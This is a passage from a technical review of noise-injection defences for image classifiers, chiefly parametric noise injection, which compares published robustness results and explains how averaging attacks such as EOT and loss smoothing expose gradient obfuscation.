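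Finally, they argue that if PNI relied on unreliable gradients, an attack with enough steps would eventually break it. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD stopped falling at about 40 steps, and PNI was still more accurate than plain adversarial training at 100 steps.

When every step relies on a single draw of the noise, we would expect a plateau from a noisy search as well as from a robust network. Suppose the noisy gradient points the right way for a given pixel value 60% of the time. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.031, the value moves back and forth among about seven positions. Its long-run average is only about half as far from the original value as the limit allows, and further steps don't bring that average any closer to the limit.

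### Deeper and wider networks

The same comparison on larger networks adds a little support for the regularisation interpretation. The table shows accuracy under PGD for seven networks, the last three of which are ResNet-20 with more channels in every layer.

| Network | Parameters | Plain adversarial training | PNI-W, noise on | PNI-W, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
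| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 0.61 million | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 1.07 million | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 4.29 million | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

With the noise off, PNI-W was less robust than plain adversarial training on every network except ResNet-56, though the gap was smaller on the larger networks. Under the weaker FGSM attack, PNI-W without noise was more robust on ResNet-44, ResNet-56 and, by 0.1 points, the widest network. In these cases, training with noise may have improved the weights somewhat.

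The gain with the noise on ranges from 1.4 points on ResNet-32 to 7.7 on ResNet-44, with no clear trend as depth increases. Some of this variation may be due to chance in training. Rakin and colleagues give no spread for the clean accuracy of noise-free networks, which suggests that they trained each network once and repeated only the test five times. Clean accuracy did not always improve, and on ResNet-44 it fell from 85.9% to 84.7%.

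Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020) later repeated the PNI-W training on ResNet-20 in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*. Over ten runs, they measured 46.11% accuracy under the same PGD attack, close to the original figure. Their clean accuracy was 82.84%, a point below that of plain adversarial training. The PGD result is thus reproducible, but the improvement in clean accuracy may not be.

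### Distances, transferred images and queries

Rakin and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the Carlini–Wagner attack had to move an image to change its label. A larger distance suggests a more robust network. The noise did not help on the widest ResNet-20, where the distance was 1.97 with plain adversarial training and 1.95 with PNI-W. On ResNet-18, it increased the distance from 2.39 to 2.62. The attack took only ten gradient steps in each stage of its search, whereas Jeddi and colleagues later allowed up to 1,000. A short search can miss the smallest change that alters the label, and so overstate the distance.

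This attack has another weakness against a random network, because it looks for an image just past the boundary between two labels, and a new noise draw can easily put such an image back on the correct side. Jeddi and colleagues changed the attack to require the wrong class to lead by a set margin κ. PNI's accuracy fell from 66.9% at κ = 0 to 16.0% at κ = 2 and 0.8% at κ = 5, so much of its apparent resistance at κ = 0 came from adversarial images that only just crossed the boundary. However, larger margins need larger changes to the image, and Jeddi and colleagues do not report how large the changes became.

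For the transfer test, Rakin and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and another with PNI-W. The PNI network had 75.13% accuracy on adversarial images built on the plain network, and the plain network had 75.23% on those built on the PNI network. They conclude that the noise hardly weakens PGD. But the two attacks had different targets, so the accuracies could be similar even if one attack was weaker, because its target could also be less robust.

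A more informative test sends images built on each network to the same third network, and Jeddi and colleagues' transfer results allow this comparison. One of their targets was a network trained with their own method, Learn2Perturb. On ResNet-20, its accuracy was 56.75% on images built on the plain network and 59.31% on images built on the PNI network, so the PNI images were weaker. On ResNet-18, the figures were 65.58% and 64.61%, so the PNI images were slightly stronger. The evidence on whether noise weakens transferred images is therefore mixed. In the supplement to the PNI paper, Rakin and colleagues report that a transfer attack built on a different architecture, AlexNet, did little damage to any network. Accuracy was 84.89% with plain adversarial training and 83.12% with PNI-W.

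The largest apparent gain was against ZOO, a query attack that Rakin and colleagues ran on 200 images. It succeeded on close to 80% of them against a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18, 69.61% with activation noise (PNI-A-a), 57.72% with weight noise (PNI-W) and 50.00% with both. With 200 images, each rate has a standard error of about three points. The drop of about 22 points with PNI-W is much too large to be chance, but the difference between PNI-W and the combined version could be. Because ZOO relies on small differences between output scores, noise in the scores can hinder it even if the network is no harder to fool.

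### Making noise cost the network less

In PNI, only the loss on attacked images keeps the noise scales from shrinking to zero. Later methods add another way to prevent this shrinking, or change the shape of the noise so that the same amount defends better against attacks.

Noise set by hand can still work better than learned noise. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares PNI-W with RobustNet, a defence that adds hand-set noise to the input and the intermediate feature maps. When both used adversarial training, RobustNet did better in most cases. Letting RobustNet learn its noise scales as PNI does usually reduced the noise too far and made the network much less robust.

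Learn2Perturb, Jeddi and colleagues' method, gives every value in a noisy layer's output its own scale θ. The noise is θ times a standard Gaussian draw, so it does not depend on the spread of the activations. Training runs for 20 epochs without noise, then alternates between updating the weights with θ fixed and updating θ with the weights fixed. As in PNI, half of the loss comes from attacked images.

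To keep the noise from vanishing, Jeddi and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards larger scales:

$$\gamma\,g(\theta) = -\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}.$$

Here γ is 0.0001, and τ grows slowly over training, so that the reward fades. The update for one scale is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\gamma}{2\tau\sqrt{\theta}},$$

where ρ is the learning rate. The last term pushes θ upwards, and it becomes stronger as θ gets smaller. The pull from the ordinary loss does the opposite. For small noise it is about ρ*h*θ, where *h* is the curvature of the loss along that value, and it fades as θ approaches zero. If *h* is positive, the two balance at

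$$\theta^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{2\rho\tau h}\right)^{2/3},$$

which is above zero. Learn2Perturb also sets a minimum value for θ and raises any scale that falls below it. In Jeddi and colleagues' plot of training on ResNet-18, the average noise scale grows and settles under Learn2Perturb but ends near zero under PNI.

Under the 7-step PGD attack, Learn2Perturb reached 51.13% accuracy on ResNet-20 and 56.06% on ResNet-18, against 45.90% and 49.42% for PNI. Its clean accuracy was one to two points lower than PNI's. Jeddi and colleagues also tried a version in which only the reward term, not the classification loss, changes θ. It still reached 50.23% on ResNet-20 and 53.33% on ResNet-18, so most of the improvement over PNI seems to come from keeping the noise large rather than from learning how much noise each value should get.

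Jeddi and colleagues tested a PGD attack that averages its gradients over 80 draws at every step. Accuracy under this attack was 48.65% with PNI and 53.34% with Learn2Perturb. They do not name the network. If it was ResNet-18, averaging lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point for PNI and almost three for Learn2Perturb, and both remained above the 43.9% of plain adversarial training. That would conflict with the ImageNet results of Popovic and colleagues, where averaging removed all of PNI's advantage.

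### Correlated noise

PNI and Learn2Perturb draw the noise on each value independently. With correlated noise, several values tend to move together, so the noise can be large along some combinations of values and small along others. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues extended PNI in this way. Their coloured noise injection (CNI) gives the noise on a layer's *N* values the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top},$$

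where Λ is diagonal and *V* has *N* rows and *M* columns. Each column of *V* describes one pattern in which the values move together. A draw combines independent noise on each value with *M* shared random numbers, one for each pattern. PNI is the special case with *M* = 0, and Zheltonozhskii and colleagues mostly used *M* = 5. Robust accuracy improved when they added a few patterns and fell again when they added too many.

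CNI learns both Λ and *V* through adversarial training, with no extra term to keep the noise from shrinking. This was enough on ResNet-20, but on the larger WideResNet-28-4 the noise grew so much that training became slow and the results were poor, so Zheltonozhskii and colleagues had to add weight decay to *V* to limit it. Learned noise therefore does not always shrink under adversarial training.

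With CNI on the weights, ResNet-20 was 48.84% accurate under 7 steps of PGD, 2.7 points more than the CNI paper's own PNI-W network, but clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points to 78.48%. On WideResNet-28-4, with 10 attack steps, accuracy was 55.76% with CNI, 53.34% with PNI and 38.58% with plain adversarial training. That last baseline looks weak, since MMA, a noise-free method that trains the network to keep images far from the boundary between labels, reached 54.86% on the same architecture. Little of the gain can therefore be credited to noise alone.

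Zheltonozhskii and colleagues do not describe averaging over noise draws in their white-box attack. When they increased the number of attack steps on a CNI network, its accuracy fell to about 33%, about 16 points below the 7-step figure. The 7-step figure therefore greatly overstated the network's robustness, although they take the result as a sign of true robustness. They give no matching curve for plain adversarial training, so the test does not show whether CNI kept any advantage.

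Eustratiadis and colleagues dispensed with adversarial training altogether. Their method, weight-covariance alignment, adds noise in one place, to the activations just before the final layer, and learns a full covariance matrix Σ for it. With ten classes the matrix is only 32 by 32. Its starting point is a bound for a classifier with two classes. Let **w** be the final layer's weights, so that the noise gives the output score a standard deviation of *s* = √(**w**ᵀΣ**w**). If an attack can shift the noise-free score by at most Δ, it can raise the probability of a wrong label by at most

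$$\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The density of a Gaussian with standard deviation *s* never exceeds 1/(*s*√(2π)), so moving the boundary by Δ can add at most Δ times that density to the probability. In the earlier worked example, *s* and the shift were both about 0.1, so the bound allows a rise of 40 percentage points. The actual rise was about 13.

The bound limits how much an attack can add to the error, but not the error itself. Very large noise would make the bound tiny but the classifier useless. The bound also applies to a single draw of the noise. With two classes, a majority vote over many draws returns the noise-free network's label, because zero-mean noise does not change which side of the boundary the score is usually on. Noise at test time then adds nothing to a voting classifier, although training with it may still have improved the weights.

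For several classes, Eustratiadis and colleagues subtract the following sum from the classification loss:

$$\sum_i \ln\big(\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_i\big),$$

where **w**ᵢ holds the final layer's weights for class *i*. Each term is the logarithm of the variance that the noise gives to one class score. If that variance approached zero, the logarithm would go to minus infinity and the loss to plus infinity, so the noise cannot vanish. A penalty on large weights and a large covariance matrix stops the network from satisfying this term just by making everything bigger. The noise does most for the bound if it lies along the directions that the final layer's weights use, which is the alignment in the method's name.

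Eustratiadis and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, as well as on three other datasets. Their attack averages the gradient over 50 draws of the noise at every step, and they found that using more than about 40 made it little stronger. They report better robustness than earlier stochastic defences, including PNI and Learn2Perturb, but they took the accuracies for those two from Jeddi and colleagues instead of running their own attack on those networks. A fair comparison would use the same averaged attack on all the defences.

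The most recent of these designs computes the noise from the effects of attacks instead of learning it by gradient descent. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) start with a network trained on clean images and attack its training images. They record how the attack changes the activations in one layer, compute the covariance of those changes, and add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer. They then freeze this layer and all earlier ones, and retrain the later ones on clean images with the noise on. The noise is largest in the directions in which attacks move the activations, so the later layers learn to ignore movement in those directions. The noise cannot vanish, because Preble and colleagues set its average variance by hand.

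The main tests used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. Under PGD with a limit of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network's accuracy was 35% with full-covariance noise. It was 13% with independent noise of a different size on each value, 9% with equal noise on every value, and 0% without noise. All three kinds of noise had the same average variance, so the differences between them came from the shape of the noise.

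A covariance computed from images with ordinary Gaussian noise worked about as well as one computed from an attack, and slightly better against strong attacks. The useful directions may therefore be those in which the early layers amplify any disturbance, not just an attacker's.

Preble and colleagues found a similar benefit in a small test on CIFAR-10 with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws in any of their attacks, so part of the benefit may come from the attacks searching less effectively for adversarial examples. Even under these attacks, adversarial training did better. On Fashion-MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, it kept 74% accuracy under PGD, compared with 57% for the shaped noise.

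## How an attacker averages the noise away

An attacker who cannot predict PNI's noise can still search for a change to the image that fools the model on average over the possible draws. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which estimates the attack's gradient from many noise draws instead of one. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) proposed EOT, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used it against several randomised defences.

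### One attack step with many draws

Let *f*(*x*, *z*) be the network's output for image *x* under noise draw *z*. EOT replaces the gradient in PGD with an average over *T* draws:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{k}, z_t),\, y\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big).$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation limit.
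2. Run the network *T* times on the current image, with new noise each time, and compute the gradient of the loss for each run.
3. Average the *T* gradients, pixel value by pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by *a* in the direction of the average's sign, and project the result back within the limit.
5. Return to step 2 with new draws.

An attack with 10 steps and 25 draws per step computes 250 gradients, while plain PGD with 10 steps computes 10.

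A gradient from a single draw is already correct on average. But PGD keeps only its sign, and the sign of a noisy number is often wrong. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient averaged over all possible draws is 0.2, and that single-draw gradients scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. With one draw, the attacker gets the right sign 58% of the time. The mean of *T* independent draws has a standard deviation of only 1/√*T*, so

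$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\big(0.2\sqrt{T}\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With 25 draws the sign is right 84% of the time, and with 100 draws 98%.

If the average gradient has size *g* and the noise has standard deviation *s*, an attacker needs about (2*s*/*g*)² draws to get the gradient's sign right 98% of the time. With *s* = 1, a pixel value with an average gradient of 0.1 needs about 400 draws. The pixel values with the smallest gradients need the most draws, but they also affect the loss least, so each extra draw helps the attacker less.

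*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) derives a sufficient condition for a stochastic network's averaged prediction to withstand an attack built from a given set of draws. The theory explains why more draws make an attack stronger and why no number of draws completely removes the effect of the noise. It also links higher robustness to a larger variance of the gradient and to a smaller average gradient. In the example above, a small average gradient protects better because it limits the harm a step does even when every sign is right. A large variance makes the sign harder to estimate, but an attacker can overcome this with more draws.

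Däubener and Fischer also conclude that the number of draws used for the prediction does not affect robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Liu and colleagues, who found that averaging 50 runs raised accuracy under weak attacks and lowered it under very strong ones.

### A checklist that PNI passed

Gradient obfuscation makes a model appear robust by giving the attack misleading gradients, although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs of it. Rakin and colleagues checked PNI for these signs and concluded that it shows none of them.

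| Sign of gradient obfuscation | Why it is suspicious | Rakin and colleagues' case that PNI lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones | Extra steps should help if the gradients are good | PGD lowers accuracy further than FGSM |
| Black-box attacks, made without the weights, do more damage than white-box ones | A white-box attacker has more information | Transferred images do less damage than direct attacks |
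| Attacks with no perturbation limit sometimes fail | Such an attacker can replace the whole image | Accuracy falls to 0% on ResNet-18 as the limit grows |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not | A guided search should beat guessing | Gradient attacks do find adversarial examples once the limit is larger, so the sign does not apply |
| A larger limit does not make the attack more successful | More room should help the attacker | Accuracy falls as the limit grows |

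They answer the point about random search with an argument, and report no random search at the usual limit. The comparison with black-box attacks is also weak evidence when the network is random, because noise hinders those attacks too. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* gives an example from the Boundary attack, which starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves it towards the original along the border between two labels. RobustNet and PNI can label the same image differently from one run to the next, and only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the search began. A black-box attack that fails for this reason shows little about the quality of the white-box gradients.

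A moderately noisy gradient can also pass the rest of the list. For example, all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image might have the gradient from the example above, 0.2 with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single-draw step then moves 58% of the values the right way and 42% the wrong way. The net effect is 16% of that of a perfect step, and because there are so many values, it varies by only about two percentage points between draws. The attack therefore progresses slowly but reliably. It does more damage with several steps than with one, and more with a larger limit, as it would against an ordinary network. Weight noise disturbs the gradients of many pixels together, so real progress would be less even, but the checklist is still better at detecting useless gradients than poor ones.

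### More steps or more draws

Rakin and colleagues also argued that PNI outperformed plain adversarial training even under 100 PGD steps. But adding steps is a different test from adding draws. EOT averages the gradients from several draws before taking the sign, whereas a longer attack with one draw per step takes the sign of each noisy gradient and adds up moves that are often wrong. The projection also discards any move beyond the limit, so once a pixel value reaches the limit, further correct moves can't offset later mistakes.

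The table shows how much this matters in the example above, again with steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.031. It gives how far the pixel value stays from its original value in the harmful direction, on average, as a share of the limit, once the attack has run long enough to settle.

| Draws per step | Sign is right | Average distance, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 70% |
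| 25 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% |

An attacker can raise the 39% by taking smaller steps, but not by taking more steps of the same size. With a step of 0.001, a single draw per step is enough to reach 91%, because only a long run of wrong moves can push the value far from the limit. The attack then takes a few hundred steps. Rakin and colleagues describe raising the number of steps to 100, but not making them smaller.

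Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They studied defences that randomly transform the image before classification, and measured an attack's computation as the number of steps times the number of draws per step. Against a defence that rotates the image by up to 90 degrees in either direction, an attack with 50 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 100% of images, as did an attack with 10 steps and five draws per step. They then repeated five published attacks that had relied on averaging, this time without it.

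| Defence | Original attack, steps × draws | Success | Attack without averaging, steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all, a discontinuous activation function | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial images | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

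For three of the five, Gao and colleagues also used a smaller step. They explain the results by implicit averaging, in which the errors of single draws partly cancel over many small steps. In the appendix, they report that attacks work best with small steps when they don't use EOT and with larger steps when they do, as the example suggests.

Averaging the gradient over several noise draws at each step helps the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and takes a majority vote over many runs. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps of 10 draws each, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw each. Gao and colleagues did not test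 PNI, and they note that their study cannot establish whether the same holds for defences that add noise elsewhere, although they expect similar results.

Their other main claim is that training a network with a defence's own noise makes the noise less protective, because the network must learn to ignore it to stay accurate. With input noise of standard deviation 0.25 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on noisy images raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, but it also raised the success rate of a targeted attack from 1.1% to 29.5%.

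They prove the claim for a simple case with two classes. Each input is a single number, centred on −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move it by 1. Without noise, 59.4% of the correctly classified inputs stay correct under attack. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 and fitting the classifier to it raises this to 65.8%, but a majority vote brings it back to 59.4%. The percentage rises only because the noise lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%, which leaves fewer correctly classified inputs to count. The share of all inputs that are correct under attack is 50% in every case.

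### PNI under EOT on ImageNet

Popovic and colleagues tested whether PNI's advantage remains when the attacker uses EOT to average over the noise. They trained the same network with and without PNI and attacked both. If the noise makes the network more robust, the PNI version should still resist the EOT attack better.

They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 150 epochs on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with noise in every convolution layer. They also adversarially fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer pretrained on all 1,000 classes, for 20 epochs, adding noise to the weights of only one fully connected layer in each block. Every attack had five random restarts, and PGD took 10 steps. EOT used 25 draws per step on ResNet-50 but only five on DeiT-S, because the larger dataset made the tests require more computation. The table shows accuracy for a perturbation limit of 4/255.

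| Network and noise scales | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, no PNI** | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| PNI-W, one per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI-W, one per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.36% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| PNI-W, one per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| PNI-A-a, one per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 56.90% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
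| PNI-A-a, one per channel | 81.92% | 67.90% | 57.84% | 55.92% | 43.34% |
| **DeiT-S, no PNI** | 65.04% | 39.98% | – | 27.24% | – |
| PNI-W, one per layer | 68.77% | 47.12% | 41.56% | 31.07% | 25.90% |
| PNI-W, one per channel | 67.40% | 45.07% | 40.78% | 30.22% | 26.11% |
| PNI-W, one per weight | 67.02% | 44.24% | 40.61% | 29.99% | 26.13% |

On ResNet-50, PNI-W with one noise scale per layer was 9.7 points ahead of the noise-free network under plain PGD but 6.4 points behind it with EOT. Popovic and colleagues also trained and tested the same eight PNI variants at a limit of 2/255, for sixteen PNI networks in all. Each did better than its noise-free counterpart under plain PGD and worse under PGD with EOT. On DeiT-S the gaps under EOT were small, between 1.1 and 1.7 points. Five draws average away less of the noise than 25, so an attack with more draws might widen them.

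Results were less uniform under FGSM, a one-step attack. With EOT, all six DeiT-S networks with PNI remained more accurate than the version without it, as did the ResNet-50 with one scale per weight at 4/255. This is weak support for PNI, because FGSM is easier to resist than PGD, and the same seven networks were less accurate than the versions without PNI under PGD.

With the noise averaged away, PNI ended up below the baseline, as it did on CIFAR-10 with the noise switched off. If the noise only hid the weaknesses of an otherwise equal network, averaging should have brought PNI level with the baseline. Most of the PNI networks also had clearly higher clean accuracy. Both results fit the earlier suggestion that the noise weakens the attack used in training, so the network learns from images that are too easy.

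To save computing time, however, Popovic and colleagues replaced the original training method with the fast adversarial training of Wong, Rice and Kolter, which builds each training image with a single gradient step from a random starting point. Rakin and colleagues' training attack took several steps, each with a new noise draw, so the noise may have weakened it less than it weakened the one-step attack. The ImageNet results show that PNI's whole advantage can come from gradient obfuscation, but they do not prove that it did in the original CIFAR-10 networks.

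The attacks also used different amounts of computation. With five restarts, PGD computes 50 gradients per image on the noise-free ResNet-50, while PGD with EOT computes 1,250 on the PNI version. Averaging does not help against a network without noise, because every draw gives the same gradient, but the attacker could use the extra computation for more steps. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about four points when the attack went from 7 to 20 steps. Equal computation might therefore narrow the 6.4-point gap, but a four-point drop would not put PNI ahead again.

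Popovic and colleagues present PNI as a counterexample to the checklist, a defence that relies on gradient obfuscation but shows none of the five signs. To show that the signs are absent, they cite Rakin and colleagues' checks on CIFAR-10, and they do not report repeating the full list on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the test, but warn that the test may still miss some cases.

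### Averaging over nearby images too

On CIFAR-10, EOT alone does much less damage to PNI. Jeddi and colleagues' attack, with 80 draws per step, still left it at 48.65% accuracy. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) got a similar result with 16 draws, then showed that a different kind of averaging makes the attack considerably stronger. The defences they attacked included weight-covariance alignment, which they had proposed earlier.

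EOT improves the estimate of the slope at the current image. If the loss rises and falls sharply from one image to the next, even the exact slope may lead only to a small local peak. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore also average over images near the current one:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{k}+\xi_i,\, z_t),\, y\big), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.05^2 I).$$

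The attacker adds *m* samples of Gaussian noise ξ to the image, computes the gradient at each noisy image, and follows the average. This approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the loss, known as its Weierstrass transform. If the added noise is too small, it does not smooth the loss, and if it is too large, the noisy images give little information about the original. A standard deviation of about 0.05 worked best.

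They compared the two kinds of averaging on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 10 attack steps. They specify in the workshop version that the baseline is ordinary PGD, with one noise draw and no neighbouring images. SE-SNN is a defence that learns noise for the layer just before the final one.

| Defence | Plain PGD | 16 nearby images | EOT, 16 draws | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
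| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

For PNI, either kind of averaging alone lowered accuracy by less than two points, while the two together lowered it by almost 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues infer that the methods solve separate problems, one caused by random gradients and the other by an uneven loss. But the combined attack computes 256 gradients per step, against 16 for each method alone, so part of its strength may come from the larger sample. EOT alone still did not match the combination when they tried up to 32 draws, but that is only an eighth of the combined attack's sample.

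Longer attacks lowered accuracy further. In the main results, PNI's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 31.4% without smoothing and 13.7% with it. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of a larger network with PNI fell from 42.3% to 24.3%. Smoothing also worked against two defences that use no noise, including k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 58.0% to 33.1% under 10 steps on CIFAR-10. An uneven loss surface can therefore mislead an attacker even when the gradients are exact.

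The 31.4% figure is hard to reconcile with Rakin and colleagues' test on the same architecture, where accuracy levelled off after 40 steps. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the stochastic defences, and their PNI network may not have matched the original. They describe PNI as including a term that stops the noise from shrinking, but the original method has no such term.

Their results also have no row for plain adversarial training, so they don't show whether PNI does worse, or by how much. Jeddi and colleagues measured 43.9% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without noise, under a shorter attack. Its accuracy would have to fall by about 30 points under the long, smoothed attack to be as low as PNI's. This seems unlikely, because the longer attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network so little, but nobody in these comparisons tested it.

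*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* had already found that averaging over ten EOT draws lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and that further draws had progressively less effect. In the same study, under a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the noise, PNI-W performed about as well as plain adversarial training for most perturbation sizes and slightly better only for large ones.

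The same study suggests that the attacker does not need to know the exact noise distribution. One experiment tested defences that added noise only to the input image and only at test time. Adversarial images made against Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, reduced a Gaussian-noise defence to 23.8% accuracy, while images made against Gaussian noise reduced it to 51.5%. The Laplace noise distorted the image more, so adversarial images that still fooled the model under it could also fool the model under the milder Gaussian noise. PNI is harder to fool this way because the network is trained with the noise, but keeping the learned noise scales secret is unlikely to add much protection.

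### What a test of a noisy network has to report

A robust accuracy for a noisy network means little unless it is reported with the attack's number of steps, draws per step and step size. The number of draws needed varies. About 40 were enough for weight-covariance alignment, but the formula above gives one hundred to several hundred for weak gradients. A convincing test therefore increases the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, and plots accuracy against the number of draws. It also retunes the step size for each number of draws, because a step that suits an averaged gradient is too large for a gradient from a single draw. Given how PNI behaved on CIFAR-10, the test should also include smoothing over nearby images.

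The comparison needs a noise-free network with the same architecture and training recipe, including the same mix of clean and attacked images. The attack on the noise-free network should use as many gradient computations in total as the attack on the noisy one, with extra steps and restarts in place of averaging. Training each network several times would show whether a difference of a few points is more than chance.

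Testers must also state how the noisy network chooses its final label. Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 runs, but many studies of PNI leave this unclear. The choice matters most when the attack is restarted several times. Suppose the tester counts an image as broken if any of five attempts gets a wrong label on a single run. An image that the network labels correctly in 90% of runs would survive all five attempts only 59% of the time, even if the attack had no effect. The tester can avoid this by choosing the strongest attempt first and then judging it on new noise draws. If the system can reject inputs, the attacker must also try to get the images accepted.

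An evaluation should also report results with the noise off, since they show how robust the weights are by themselves. Turning the noise off also allows a quick check on the EOT attack. The tester builds adversarial images on the noise-free network, where the gradients are exact, and then classifies them with the noise on. If these images cause more errors than the ones from EOT, the EOT attack was too weak, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

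## Where randomness still raises the attacker's cost

An attacker can correct misleading gradients by averaging over noise draws, but still cannot predict the next draw. This unpredictability matters, for example, in a game where the defender has two classifiers, A and B, that both label an image correctly. Within the perturbation limit, one change to the image fools only A, another fools only B, and no change fools both. The table gives the defender's accuracy.

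| Attacker's change | A alone | B alone | A or B, by a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that fools A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The one that fools B | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the defender always uses A, an informed attacker picks the first change and accuracy is 0. Always using B is no better. If the defender tosses a coin for each image, either change works only half the time. The attacker would need to see the toss to do better, and knowing that the coin is fair does not help.

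The gain disappears if some third change fools both classifiers. For a noisy network, each draw η of the noise gives a slightly different classifier, and the accuracy on image *x* against a fully informed attacker is

$$1-\max_{\delta}\;P_\eta\big(\text{the network with noise } \eta \text{ mislabels } x+\delta\big).$$

Noise therefore gives a real advantage only if the changes that fool some draws fail on others. PNI's noisy networks share their underlying weights, and most of their layers have very little noise, so their weaknesses probably overlap heavily. In the ImageNet results of Popovic and colleagues, averaging over draws removed PNI's whole advantage, which fits this explanation.

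The game also shows how averaging can fail as an attack. If the two changes point in opposite directions, the gradients of A and B can cancel. An attack that follows the average gradient then makes no progress, and a tester would report 100% accuracy when the true figure is 50%.

### When a random classifier beats a fixed one

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that randomisation can improve on any fixed classifier in a two-class problem. Their attacker can change any image but incurs a penalty λ for each one changed (or, in a second version, a penalty that grows with the size of the change). For any classifier *h*₁, the defender finds the classifier *h*₂ that does best against the best attack on *h*₁, then uses *h*₁ with probability α and *h*₂ otherwise. If α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, this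 mixture has a strictly lower penalised error than *h*₁ alone, even after the attacker adapts to it. The theorem does not quantify the improvement, and it assumes that the attacker does not randomise.

Their test on CIFAR-10 used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial images made against the first, the rest of the time. Under 100 steps of PGD adapted to the mixture, accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. With only two networks, the attack could compute the average exactly, so the gain cannot be due to the attack using too few random draws. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) nevertheless broke this defence with an attack designed for classifiers chosen at random, and found that earlier adaptive attacks had overestimated the robustness of such classifiers.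 Cancelling gradients, as in the game, may partly explain the overestimate.

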